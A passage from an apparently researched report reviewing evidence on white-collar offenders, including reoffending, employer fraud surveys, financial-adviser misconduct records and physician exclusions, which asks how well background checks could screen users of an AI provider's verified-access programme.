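Reoffending here means any new event on the FBI record, usually an arrest. In every row, the people sentenced to prison did slightly or substantially worse, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Further analysis that accounted for deaths and possible later reoffending also found no sign that prison reduced or increased reoffending.

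The comparison was not a true experiment. Judges may have noticed something in a defendant that the model left out, and that would make prison look more harmful than it is. Over half of the sentences were for six months or less, so the study provides little evidence about long ones. It also measures only how prison affects the person punished, so it can't show whether fear of prison keeps colleagues honest.

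Weisburd and colleagues suggest that a few months in prison added little for crisis responders and opportunity takers because prosecution had already shocked them. For the others, they suggest, the sentence was too short and too far in the past to matter. Half of the people who reoffended took more than three years to do so. People who were fined went much longer before reoffending, but judges tended to fine people who seemed prosperous and settled, so the fines themselves may have had no effect.

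Offenders who had been arrested before their white-collar conviction were much more likely than the others to get into trouble again soon after it, but the gap shrank over time. Among people who had stayed out of trouble for five to seven years, the number of earlier arrests no longer made a noticeable difference. So a twenty-year-old conviction with no trouble since is probably weak evidence against an applicant.

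### Other samples

Benson and Moore (1992), in *Are White-collar and Common Offenders the Same?*, tested Gottfredson and Hirschi's self-control theory with pre-sentence reports from eight federal districts. The theory predicts that white-collar offenders commit as wide a range of crimes as other offenders and have as many problems such as drink and drugs. Some fit this prediction, but a large majority did not. Nearly 40 percent of the white-collar offenders had an earlier arrest, close to the Yale figure. This agreement is only modest support for the figure, since both studies used the same federal court system in the 1970s.

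Evidence from the Netherlands is more independent. *Criminal Trajectories of White-collar Offenders* (van Onna, van der Geest and colleagues, 2014) traced the registered offences of 644 prosecuted white-collar offenders back to the age of 12. Two groups, together 78 percent, had started offending as adults and offended rarely, while the other 22 percent had started in adolescence and offended often. That resembles the Yale split between conventional people and persistent criminals. The study stopped at the prosecution, so it can't show who reoffended afterwards. Most of the cases were serious and complex ones from a special unit of the prosecution service.

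Dutch fraudsters sampled in a different way had more extensive criminal records. Van der Geest and colleagues started with people who had a criminal case of any kind in 1977 and selected the 1,160 who had a fraud conviction at some point in their lives. Most also had substantial records for other serious crimes, chiefly property offences such as theft and handling stolen goods. On average, the first fraud came 8.7 years after the first crime of another sort. Only 47 percent were sporadic offenders. Sampling people who had a criminal case in a given year favours frequent offenders, so 47 percent is probably too low for fraudsters in general, and the earlier figure of 78 percent may be too high.

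Choosing offenders from the press gives a different picture again. *Characteristics of white-collar criminals* (2012) used a year of Norwegian financial newspapers to find 67 people who had received jail sentences. The typical offender was a 46-year-old man with no earlier crime who held a leading position but was not highly educated. Newspapers prefer stories about bosses, so the sample is weak evidence of how many bosses offend.

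An AI provider's verified users would have jobs and mostly clean records when they applied, so they would resemble the prosecuted Dutch white-collar offenders more than the wider group of fraudsters, and a record check would reveal little about them. A Danish study supports this. *Do Financial Misconduct Experiences Spur White-Collar Crime?* (Andersen, Hanspal and Meisner Nielsen, 2019) used police records for the whole population aged 20 to 60 to study customers of banks that collapsed in the financial crisis. Customers of failed banks that the authorities had charged with misconduct were two to three times as likely to get a white-collar conviction afterwards as customers of failed banks that faced no charges. Almost all of the increase came from people with no criminal history, and more than 60 percent of the new convictions led to prison.

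Both groups had lost money in a bank failure, so Andersen and colleagues think losses can't explain the difference. They argue that seeing bankers behave badly, and sometimes retire on generous pensions, weakened people's own moral restraint. They infer this from the pattern of convictions, without having asked the customers. Whatever the cause, a check made before the crisis would have passed nearly all the people who account for the increase.

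### Executives and their families

Finland's registers let researchers study executives who were never in trouble alongside those who were. Kallunki, Kallunki and colleagues linked the records of chief executives and directors to those of their parents in *Family Matters*, a paper in the Journal of Accounting Research. The University of Oulu's *Family background strongly linked to financial misconduct by corporate executives* reports that the study covered nearly 76,000 people who worked at more than 64,000 companies between 1995 and 2019.

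UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school of one of the researchers, reports in *Does financial wrongdoing run in the family?* that executives were 153 percent more likely to commit financial misconduct if a parent had committed it. The link survived controls for education, income, earlier offences and the company. It was about five times stronger when the parent had gone to prison than when the parent had only been fined, which is a second reason to doubt that prison deters crime as judges intend. Parents and children also tended to commit the same type of financial offence. Convicted executives were more likely than others to have a spouse who had committed financial crimes, and growing up in an area with a lot of financial crime was another risk factor.

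These patterns fit Sutherland's idea that people learn crime from those around them. They fit less well with Cressey's finding that most of the embezzlers he studied couldn't say where their excuses came from. The researchers don't claim that parents cause the offences, but interviews with police and prosecutors suggested that the authorities weren't simply investigating people because of their families.

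The finding is nearly useless for screening. About three executives in every 1,000 faced prosecution for a financial offence in a given year. If having an offending parent raises that by 153 percent, the rate is still only seven or eight in 1,000, so a check that rejected everyone with such a parent would turn away more than 99 people for each one prosecuted in a given year. Most people would also find it unfair to reject someone for a father's tax fraud.

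About 20 percent of the listed-company executives in the earlier Finnish study had a conviction of some kind, so a rule against any conviction would exclude them, largely for driving offences. The University of Oulu's researchers still recommend checking the criminal background of anyone chosen to run a listed company, because other studies link convictions to reckless financial decisions and aggressive tax planning. Their advice makes more sense for choosing one chief executive, whose file a board can read closely, than for sorting thousands of applicants automatically.

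### Offences and people that courts miss

Weisburd and colleagues point out that prosecutors may bring a civil case instead of a criminal one, so there may be no arrest on record. The engineer's permit violation is an example. A land fraud that runs for several years may also lead to a single arrest, so someone with only one recorded offense may have been committing fraud for years. Andersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that most corporate fraud goes undetected, and the people who commit this undetected fraud may well be more skilled than those who are convicted.

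Surveys can reach people whom no court has dealt with. *Vem är den ekonomiske brottslingen?* ("Who is the economic criminal?") used the 2004 European Social Survey to compare four types of crime in seven countries. The profile of offenders was fairly uniform, but it varied enough by crime and country to favour the broad definition over Sutherland's. However, people may not admit to fraud even when their answers are anonymous.

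Convictions alone also can't show which occupations are risky. In the Yale data, 16 percent of the bank embezzlers were owners or officers, but the sample contains no honest officers or tellers, so we can't tell from it how common embezzlement is in either job. The Finnish study has a proper count of executives and reports three prosecutions per 1,000 executives a year, but it gives no comparable rate for their employees, so it can't show whether people become more or less likely to offend as they move up.

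## Who is caught at work: employers' fraud investigations

Employers investigate many frauds that never reach a court. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has collected such cases from its members since 1996. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), it asked fraud examiners to describe the largest occupational fraud they had each investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. They had to have finished the investigation and be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories.

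The median case cost the employer $104,000 and went undetected for 12 months. The accountant who invents a supplier would not be unusual among these cases. Billing schemes, which include invoices for fictitious goods, appeared in 21 percent of them, with a median loss of $90,000. Forgery was also routine, with fraudsters making fake paper documents in 39 percent of cases and fake electronic ones in 28 percent.

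ACFE counts only frauds against the offender's own employer, so its cases would not include a security researcher who attacks a stranger's network. They also leave out price-fixing and other offences that profit the employer.

### Rank, tenure and education

| Rank | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
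| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |

A typical fraud by an owner or executive costs more than nine times as much as one by a junior employee, because it lasts almost three times as long and costs more than three times as much per month. This fits Shapiro's prediction that harm per offence rises with the trust placed in the offender, and opportunity theorists' prediction that well-placed offenders take longer to discover.

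Losses also rise with tenure and education. The median loss was $50,000 for people in their first year and $200,000 for those with more than ten years' service. It was $55,000 for those with only a high school education, $145,000 for those with a university degree and $234,000 for those with a postgraduate degree. ACFE thinks the better educated probably steal more because they hold more complex jobs with access to more resources. Long-serving employees probably steal more for a similar reason, since people tend to get promoted. ACFE doesn't separate these influences, so rank, tenure and education may largely measure the same thing.

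The ACFE data do not show how often senior or educated people offend. Owners and executives committed 16 percent of the frauds, and in most large companies they are a much smaller share of the staff. But the data overrepresent senior offenders because examiners report only their largest case. An examiner who has investigated a cashier's theft of $5,000, a clerk's $40,000 of false expenses and a finance director's $500,000 of kickbacks will report only the finance director. Fifty-nine percent of the examiners had investigated more than five cases in the previous two years, so they left out most of their cases. Senior people's frauds also take longer to discover, so some of those are missing too, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

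Choosing the largest case also inflates the losses. A junior employee's fraud gets into the data only if it cost more than any other case the examiner handled, so the typical junior fraud probably costs well under $50,000. The real gap between junior and senior frauds may therefore be wider than the table shows.

The same problem affects the finding that 62 percent of the fraudsters had a university degree. That share would be high for warehouse staff but normal for accountants, and ACFE has no figures for the fraudsters' honest colleagues to compare it with.

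ACFE also reports that fraudsters have "moved up the org chart" since its first survey in 1996, when 58 percent were ordinary employees and 12 percent were owners or executives. The change may partly reflect who answered the survey and where they worked. In 1996, ACFE required every certified examiner to submit a case, however old, and it didn't include cases from outside the United States in the main survey until 2010.

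An older set of ACFE cases avoids some of these problems, because the association asked examiners for their most recent completed case. Holtfreter (2004), in *Responses to Occupational Fraud*, analysed 1,142 of these cases from surveys in 1997–98 and 2001–02. People who falsified their employer's accounts tended to be older, better-educated men in management. Those who stole assets or took bribes were younger on average and as likely to be women as men. *Is occupational fraud "typical" white-collar crime?* (2005), on the same cases, compares this second group to the middle-class offenders in the Yale court records.

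Sutherland's image of the high-status offender fits one kind of occupational fraud, false accounts, which appeared in only 6 percent of the 2026 cases. These cases had by far the highest median cost, $1 million, but that figure measures how far the accounts were wrong, not how much anyone took.

### What employers knew before hiring

Employers had run a background check on 64 percent of the fraudsters before hiring them, and 88 percent of those checks found nothing worrying. The other 12 percent raised a concern, but the employer hired the person anyway. Employers had checked the criminal records of half of the fraudsters, but had verified the education of only a third and checked the references of about as many.

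ACFE reports that 88 percent of the fraudsters had never been charged with fraud, 6 percent had been charged but not convicted, and 4 percent had been convicted. Probation officers found earlier arrests for a larger share of the Yale sample, 43 percent, but that figure covers arrests for any offence.

ACFE correctly concludes that criminal record checks alone would not have prevented most of these frauds, but the checks may still prevent others. Applicants rejected after a check never get the chance to steal from that employer, so the survey can't count the thefts they would have committed there. If every employer checked every applicant and rejected anyone with a criminal record, every fraudster in the next survey would have passed a check, even if the checks had kept out thousands of thieves.

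The 4 percent with a fraud conviction is equally hard to interpret without a comparison group. A conviction doesn't help predict fraud if 4 percent of honest staff also have one, but it does if only half a percent do, because convictions are then about eight times as common among fraudsters. The lower figure is more plausible because fraud convictions are rare, but ACFE's cases can't settle the question.

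*Predicting the Counterproductive Employee in a Child-to-Adult Prospective Study* (Roberts, Harms and colleagues, 2007) shows how misleading it can be to look only at employees who misbehave. It used data on 930 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. A diagnosis of conduct disorder in adolescence, meaning a persistent pattern of violating other people's rights, predicted misconduct at work at 26, a broad category that can include absenteeism and theft. Convictions from before people started work did not predict it. Police records showed that 25 percent of the men and 12 percent of the women had a conviction by the age of 18, not counting traffic offences. A manager who looked only at badly behaved male employees and found that a quarter had a teenage conviction might well have blamed their pasts, even though a quarter of all the men in the study had one.

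The Dunedin convictions were mostly for property crimes, drugs and violence, and the workers were young, so the study doesn't show that a fraud conviction at 40 is meaningless. But Roberts and colleagues measured people's backgrounds before they took a job and included those who behaved well, information that employers' case files lack.

Employment history reveals a little more than criminal records. Eighty-five percent of the fraudsters had no known discipline for fraud, 8 percent had been punished without losing a job, and 6 percent had lost a job over it. Among those with a history of discipline, 53 percent had been disciplined only by the employer they later defrauded, so that employer already had the information. Another 45 percent had been in trouble at a previous employer, which a frank reference might have revealed. An AI provider that asks only whether an applicant holds a job would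 miss both groups.

### How employers find out

Tips uncovered 43 percent of the cases, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Most employers didn't discover the fraud by reviewing credentials or records. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent. Tips have been the most common method in every edition of the survey.

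An AI provider has fewer people to rely on for tips than an employer does. A colleague may notice that nobody has ever met a supplier, but she can't see what the accountant typed into a chatbot at home. The provider sees the conversation but not the invoice. An employer who has vouched for a user, or someone the user has attacked, could still tip off the provider if it gives them somewhere to report.

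Frauds that employers found through surveillance or monitoring had run for a median of 6 months, compared with 24 months for those they learned of from the police. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of monitoring if the frauds that employers miss are also the best hidden.

ACFE also asked about 20 behavioral warning signs, and 84 percent of the fraudsters had shown at least one. The most common were living beyond their means (39 percent), financial difficulties (29 percent) and an unusually close association with a vendor or customer (17 percent). Twelve percent were reluctant to share their duties. Separately, 45 percent had trouble at work before or during the fraud, such as a poor evaluation, a refused promotion or fear of losing the job.

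These figures may overstate how easily offenders can be spotted early, because the examiners answered after they knew who was guilty. A clerk's new car may seem unremarkable until investigators find the false invoices and count it as a sign that she was living beyond her means. Examiners may also look harder for such signs when the fraud is large. ACFE found a median loss of $125,000 in cases with at least one sign and $94,000 in cases with none, a difference that could reflect how thoroughly people investigated as much as how the fraudsters behaved.

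Many honest employees would also show at least one of the 20 signs. If each sign applied to 5 percent of honest employees, and the signs were unrelated, 64 percent would have at least one. But the signs overlap, since people with financial difficulties are more likely to complain about their pay, so the true share would be lower for the same 5 percent. ACFE didn't ask about innocent colleagues, so no one can work out how many of them an employer would wrongly suspect.

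The warning signs are relevant to Cressey's theory because his embezzlers were hiding their problems. Examiners could identify financial difficulties in 29 percent of the fraudsters, which suggests that other people knew about some of these problems. But the examiners may have learned about the debts only from bank statements after the fact.

### Controls and losses

For each of 18 anti-fraud controls, ACFE compared organisations that had the control at the time of the fraud with organisations that lacked it. All 18 were associated with lower median losses, and all but one with faster detection. The table shows six of them.

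| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Duration with it | Duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
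| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

Some of these controls make obvious sense. A fraudster who has to take two weeks off must let someone else handle her accounts, and that person may notice a supplier with no phone number. Surprise audits give her no time to hide the evidence.

The result for codes of conduct is harder to believe. Most codes are documents that staff sign in their first week, and signing one is unlikely to halve what a thief takes. A better explanation is that organisations with a written code are also better run in other ways. Only 57 percent of organisations with fewer than 100 staff had a code, compared with 95 percent of larger ones, and small organisations were also much less likely to have each of the other controls on the list. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the median loss was $126,000 in the smallest organisations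 and $123,000 in the largest. But if good management explains the result for codes of conduct, it may also explain part of the result for surprise audits.

Better detection can also make losses look smaller without saving any money. ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025) acknowledges that some frauds never come to light. Suppose three companies with data monitoring lose $20,000, $80,000 and $300,000 to fraud, and three companies without it lose the same amounts. If the monitored companies discover every fraud but the unmonitored company that lost $20,000 never notices, the median known loss is $80,000 with monitoring and $190,000 without it.

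Holtfreter proposed testing whether a control such as an anonymous hotline reduces fraud by measuring fraud in an organisation before and after introducing it. She noted that cause could also run the other way, since an organisation may adopt a control because it has already suffered a fraud. In her own data, background checks had no significant effect. This is limited evidence against them, because every organisation in the data had suffered a fraud and she was comparing one kind of fraud with another. She acknowledged that there might have been more fraud without the checks.

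Despite these doubts, most of the controls with the largest differences examine what people do after they are hired. They resemble the controls Shapiro described for people already in positions of trust.

### Punishment and the records it leaves

Employers dismissed 75 percent of the ordinary employees they caught, 68 percent of the managers and 52 percent of the owners and executives. Two percent of employees, 2 percent of managers and 12 percent of owners and executives received no internal punishment. Part of this gap exists because owners are hard to fire. ACFE groups owners with executives, so its figures can't show how leniently employers treat salaried executives.

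Employers reported 54 percent of cases to law enforcement, down from 69 percent in 2008. Of those reported, 72 percent ended in a conviction, so about four in ten of all these cases led to a conviction. Among organisations that didn't report a case, 51 percent considered internal discipline sufficient and 35 percent feared bad publicity.

Mason Wilder, ACFE's research director, says in Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026) that some fraudsters treat dismissal as a minor setback, find another job with the same weakness in its controls, and commit fraud again with a clean record. Holtfreter made the same argument two decades earlier, and added that each dismissal without prosecution lets the offender keep building an impressive work history.

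She also found that better-educated offenders were less likely to face a criminal referral in the 2001–02 cases, but not in those from 1997–98. If the later pattern still holds, a clean criminal record is weaker evidence of honesty in an applicant with a postgraduate degree than in one who left school at 18.

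## Licensed professions: who breaks the rules, and what tighter screening changed

Professional registers list honest members as well as offenders, so they can show how common misconduct is in a profession. The best-studied register covers American financial advisers, who must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that Congress authorized to police brokers. FINRA publishes each adviser's job history, customer disputes and disciplinary record on a free website called BrokerCheck.

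### Advisers with a record

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected these records for about 1.2 million people registered at some point between 2005 and 2015. They counted six of FINRA's 23 categories of entries as misconduct, covering customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award against the adviser; final criminal, civil and regulatory findings; and departures from a job after allegations. They left out personal bankruptcies, pending cases and complaints that the adviser defeated.

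On this definition, 7.28 percent of advisers had a misconduct record, and 0.60 percent got a new entry in any one year. The median settlement was $40,000. Of the advisers with a record, 27 percent (rounded up to a third in the abstract) had more than one entry, compared with the roughly 2 percent expected by chance. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to get a new entry in a given year.

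Unlike court records, these figures can be used to calculate the share of new misconduct committed by advisers who already have a record. If 7 percent of advisers have a record and they offend at five times the average rate, they account for 7 × 5 = 35 percent of each year's new misconduct. The other 65 percent comes from advisers with clean records. The table applies this calculation to 10,000 advisers.

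| | Advisers | New misconduct within a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a record | 700 | 21 | 3.0% |
| Without a record | 9,300 | 39 | 0.42% |
| All | 10,000 | 60 | 0.60% |

Barring everyone with a record would have kept out 21 of the 60 people who offended that year, along with 679 people who did not. Over a longer period, fewer of the 679 would be false positives, since some would offend later.

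The 35 percent figure is approximate. Egan and colleagues estimated that an adviser with a record was 2.40 percentage points more likely to offend in a given year than a colleague without one. Adding that to the 0.60 percent average gives 3 percent, or five times the average. Strictly, the 2.40 points should be added to the lower rate for advisers without a record, which reduces the share to about 34 percent.

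A more important assumption is that the gap between colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and year, matches the gap across the whole industry. Advisers with records tend to gather at firms where misconduct is common, so the industry-wide gap is probably wider and the true share is probably above 35 percent. On the other hand, one dispute can produce several entries over more than one year, which would make a single offence look like two. The calculation also ignores how much each offender cost clients and includes only reported misconduct.

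Everyone on BrokerCheck is or was registered, so the data can't show whether licensing makes people more honest. But a provider that checked only for the licence would admit all 10,000 advisers, including the 700 whose misconduct records it could find with a free search.

A recent entry is much more informative than an old one. In the year after an offence, 11 percent of advisers got another entry, compared with about 4 percent in the fifth year and 1.5 percent in the ninth, which was still two and a half times the average. The later figures include advisers who had offended again in the meantime, so someone with nine clean years is probably a lower risk than 1.5 percent suggests. That would fit the Yale court records, in which earlier arrests no longer mattered noticeably after five to seven years without trouble.

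More elaborate prediction models catch more offenders but flag more people. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2020) cites an estimate by Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin that the riskiest fifth of brokers, ranked using information available beforehand, accounted for more than 55 percent of the cases of harm. A provider using such a model would have to turn away one broker in five to avoid a little over half of those cases.

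Some brokers have clean records only because an arbitrator deleted an allegation. Honigsberg and Jacob found that brokers filed 6,660 requests for deletion between 2007 and 2016, equal to about 12 percent of the allegations customers and firms made. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers who had won a deletion were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct.

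FINRA draws up each list of possible arbitrators at random, so the researchers could also compare brokers who got lenient lists with those who got strict ones. They found that winning a deletion led to more trouble afterwards, mostly further allegations that the broker also got deleted. One explanation is that FINRA punishes repeat offenders more harshly, and a deleted offence no longer counts. Part of the 65 percent therefore belongs to people whose earlier records were deleted.

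### Firms and colleagues

Misconduct is concentrated in certain firms. Egan and colleagues found that more than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. ThinkAdvisor's *Naming and Shaming Discourages Advisor Misconduct* (2025) gives figures from early 2024 for about 450 firms with at least 100 advisers. At a quarter of these firms, fewer than 2 percent of advisers had a record. The share was 18 percent among the worst tenth of firms and 36 percent among the worst hundredth.

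The job market helps advisers with misconduct records stay in the industry. Almost half of advisers who commit misconduct are no longer in the same job the following year, but 44 percent of those who lose their jobs find another in the industry within a year. They tend to go to firms that already employ more people with records, and those firms are less likely to dismiss anyone for a new offence. According to *Misconduct and market implications* (2026), such an adviser can still be worth hiring partly because much of the money he manages follows him when he changes firms.

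These patterns could arise because dishonest people choose the same employers. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) tested whether colleagues also influence one another by studying 483 mergers between advisory firms from 1999 to 2011, which gave advisers new co-workers they hadn't chosen.

In the paper's example, a firm with branches in Atlanta, Boston and Chicago buys another with branches in Boston, Chicago and Detroit. The firms' Boston offices combine, as do their Chicago offices. Only the buyer's Boston staff have a history of fraud. The acquired firm's Boston advisers now work with those staff, while their former colleagues in Chicago have new co-workers with clean records. Both groups went through the same merger, so if the Boston group then commits more fraud than the Chicago group, the merger itself can't be the explanation.

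The researchers found more fraud among advisers whose new co-workers had a history of it. The effect was stronger between people of similar age or the same ethnicity, and when two branches combined, the larger influenced the smaller more than the reverse. They also assigned advisers to branches at random 5,000 times, and the results indicated that their finding was unlikely to be due to chance. However, their loose definition of fraud covers customer complaints that were not withdrawn or dismissed, including those about unsuitable investments and unauthorised trades.

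Like the Finnish study of executives' families, this supports Sutherland's view that people learn offending from those around them. If known offenders draw colleagues into offending, removing them would also prevent some first offences by people with clean records, so the benefit would be larger than the calculation behind the 35 percent suggests. Two of the researchers add, in an account for the American Association for Physician Leadership, that honest staff rarely reform dishonest ones.

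Publicity may reduce misconduct at the worst firms. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2024), in *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers*, estimated that misconduct fell by about a tenth at firms that had been publicly named for having a lot of it. According to ThinkAdvisor, the rate fell at the 20 worst firms, whose names had become public, but not at the next 20. Publicity may not explain the whole drop, because the worst firms on any list tend to do better the next time, since part of their bad result was bad luck.

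### Physicians

Physicians' records make it possible to compare graduates of famous and ordinary schools. *Characteristics of Physicians Excluded From US Medicare and State Public Insurance Programs* (Chen, Blumenthal and Jena, 2018) compared doctors whom US authorities barred from public insurance between 2007 and 2017 with a database of the country's licensed physicians. The authorities had barred them for fraud (such as billing for services nobody provided), other crimes in delivering health care, or unlawful prescribing of controlled drugs.

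Chen and colleagues counted 2,222 excluded doctors, or 0.29 percent of the total. That is far below the 7 percent of financial advisers with a record, but exclusion is a severe penalty, whereas a settled complaint is enough to give an adviser a record. The number of exclusions also depends on how hard the authorities look. It rose from 236 in 2007 to 670 in 2017, and they think new funding and software for detecting false bills explain at least part of the increase. West Virginia had 5.77 exclusions per 1,000 physicians, and Montana had none.

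Graduates of the 20 top-ranked medical schools were less likely than other doctors to be excluded from public insurance programs (0.21 percent against 0.30 percent). Differences in age, sex, specialty and other factors accounted for about half of that gap. The graduates' odds of exclusion for fraud were almost the same as other doctors' (0.97 times, with a margin of error from 0.81 to 1.15), but their odds of exclusion for other health crimes were lower (0.66 times).

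Whether a doctor currently held a teaching post at a medical school was a better guide to the risk of fraud than where he had trained decades earlier. Doctors with such a post had about half the odds of exclusion for fraud, even after the same adjustments. One likely reason is that they have less opportunity, because a doctor at a teaching hospital may work among colleagues and leave the billing to a separate office. Another is that medical schools may choose their staff carefully. The study can't separate these explanations.

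Older doctors were also more likely to face exclusion, with odds of fraud 3.75 times higher at ages 55 to 64 than under 35. The youngest had practised for only part of the period, so they had less time to offend or get caught. Psychiatrists' odds were more than twice those of doctors in the study's reference group of miscellaneous specialties.

Medical boards, which license doctors, discipline more people for a wider range of faults. *The Characteristics of Psychiatrists Disciplined by Professional Colleges in Canada* reports that about 0.5 percent of doctors are disciplined each year in the United States and 0.1 percent in Canada. The paper attributes the difference partly to licensing policies and to how readily people sue, so it isn't evidence that American doctors misbehave five times as often.

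Repeat offenders seem to matter less among Canadian psychiatrists than among financial advisers. About 6 percent of the disciplined psychiatrists were repeat offenders, and they accounted for 11 percent of the cases. If everyone else had one case each, striking off every psychiatrist after a first offence would have prevented only about 5 percent of the cases during the ten years of the study. Some of the worst offenders had presumably already lost their licences, so they could not appear in the data again.

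Boards often punish incompetence rather than dishonesty. *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* covers 3,128 proceedings in the five most populous American states. Negligence made up 28.7 percent of the offences, poor record-keeping 14.9 percent, inappropriate prescribing 13.5 percent and criminal activity 9.0 percent. An AI provider that rejected every doctor with a disciplinary record would turn away many whose only offence was poor record-keeping.

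Illegal opioid prescribing comes closest to position-limited misuse, because doctors need a licence to write the prescriptions. *Characteristics of criminal cases against physicians charged with opioid-related offenses* found 372 physicians in American news reports of such cases between 1995 and 2019. Nine in ten were men, the average age was 58.6, and about half worked in family or internal medicine. The list depends on what journalists chose to report, so it can't show how common these offences are, but it is hard to see how a check on medical credentials would have excluded these people before they offended.

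Smaller complaints might have given some warning. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* notes that inappropriate comments or touching almost always come before sexual violations by doctors, and urges boards to keep records of complaints even when they led to no action. This evidence, like ACFE's evidence on warning signs, leaves out people who showed the sign but never went further.

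### Background checks and exams

Financial regulators and firms already screen people before they become advisers, so researchers can study those whom the screening let through. In *Financial Gatekeepers and Investor Protection*, Law and Mills (2019) compared advisers who had criminal records before entering the profession with those who did not. FINRA's panels have admitted people with such records, in one case calling the offences "youthful indiscretions". The case of Felix Sater supports a stricter approach. He was convicted of assault in 1993 for attacking another broker and later pleaded guilty to racketeering over a share fraud that cost investors at least $40 million, but he was permanently banned only in 2000.

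According to a summary by Law and Mills, advisers with earlier criminal records were over 30 percent more likely to have later customer complaints and to commit misconduct. Their complaints were also more likely to end in settlements above $100,000. The firms that employed these advisers did not make up for the added risk to clients with better returns or lower fees on their mutual funds.

A 30 percent increase is small compared with the fivefold risk associated with earlier misconduct on the job. It would raise the average rate of 0.60 percent a year to about 0.78 percent, so more than 99 out of 100 such advisers would have no new misconduct in a given year. Criminal record checks are probably more useful than this suggests, though, because firms and FINRA had already reviewed these people's records and accepted them. The applicants they rejected, who were presumably more worrying, never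 had the chance to generate complaints. The same selection hides the effect of background checks in ACFE's cases.

In the Dunedin study, teenage convictions didn't predict misconduct at work, which conflicts with Law and Mills's result. But the Dunedin workers were 26 and did all sorts of jobs. Law and Mills's result concerns people who handle other people's savings, so it's the better guide to a profession in which clients have to trust someone they can't easily check.

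In 2010 the investment adviser licence kept its name, but its qualifying exam shifted from rules and ethics towards technical material. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had taken different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the version with more on rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

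That is a surprisingly large effect for part of a multiple-choice exam. The two groups qualified at different times, so the comparison works only if the exam, and not something else about entering the profession before 2010, made the difference. The researchers think the exam changed people's sense of what conduct is acceptable, and didn't just teach them particular rules or attract different candidates. Andrew Sutherland, one of the three, told MIT Sloan that ethics training can raise both how much people value their reputation and how much misconduct would trouble them. This fits Cressey's view that an offence depends on the offender having a justification ready beforehand. If the result holds, an access programme might benefit from training users on acceptable use as well as checking who they are.

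### Brokers who dropped one licence and kept another

Tighter screening can also move people beyond a regulator's oversight. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, pointed out that many American financial advisers can choose between federal oversight and state insurance regulators, and that advisers with a history of misconduct have reason to prefer the more lenient regime. Their 2025 paper, *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, tested what happened when FINRA became stricter with such advisers.

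The three main regimes overlap considerably. Brokers, who buy and sell securities for clients, answer mainly to FINRA. Investment advisers, who give continuing advice, answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or, at small firms, to state securities regulators. Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar found in 2019 that the SEC is stricter than the state regulators. Insurance agents answer only to the states, yet many sell annuities, contracts that pay an income, often in retirement, and can work much like an investment fund. About 42 percent of FINRA's brokers hold at least one other registration in a given year.

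Insurance is the most loosely regulated of the three. FINRA inspects more than half of its firms in a typical year and holds them responsible for their brokers, while insurers have little or no responsibility for the agents who sell their products. Customers have no national website where they can look up an agent's past. One man lost his clients' money and, according to FINRA, sent them false account statements. FINRA barred him from the brokerage industry in 2008, and the federal commodities regulator fined him $150,000 two years later. In 2022 he still held five insurance licences in Florida and sold products for at least 20 companies. He had been in insurance since 1978, so he hadn't needed a new licence.

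His path was common. After serious misconduct, brokers with no other registration were two to four percentage points more likely to give up their FINRA registration within a year. For those who also had an insurance licence, the increase was about 36 points larger. Brokers without an insurance licence were also two to four times as likely as usual to get one after serious misconduct, but no more likely to register as investment advisers.

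In 2018 FINRA proposed that firms consult it before hiring anyone with a substantial record, which could mean a long and costly approval process. Brokers counted as high-risk if they had a criminal conviction or plea or, in the past five years, two or more serious events such as settlements of at least $15,000. In 2019 it proposed that firms employing many such people might have to set aside money for injured customers. FINRA adopted both rules largely as proposed in 2021, but firms had already begun dismissing high-risk brokers in anticipation. The rules would have covered 4,062 brokers in 2018, about 0.6 percent of all brokers.

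Honigsberg and colleagues compared each high-risk broker with others at the same firm, in the same county and year, who had similar experience and qualifications but fell outside FINRA's definition of high-risk. For example, two brokers in a Tampa office in 2019 might both have insurance licences, but one has paid two settlements of $20,000 in the past five years and the other only one. If the firm loses business or Florida changes its insurance rules, both are affected, but FINRA's proposals target only the first. So if the first becomes more likely to leave FINRA after 2018, and the gap between such pairs had been steady before, the proposals are the probable cause.

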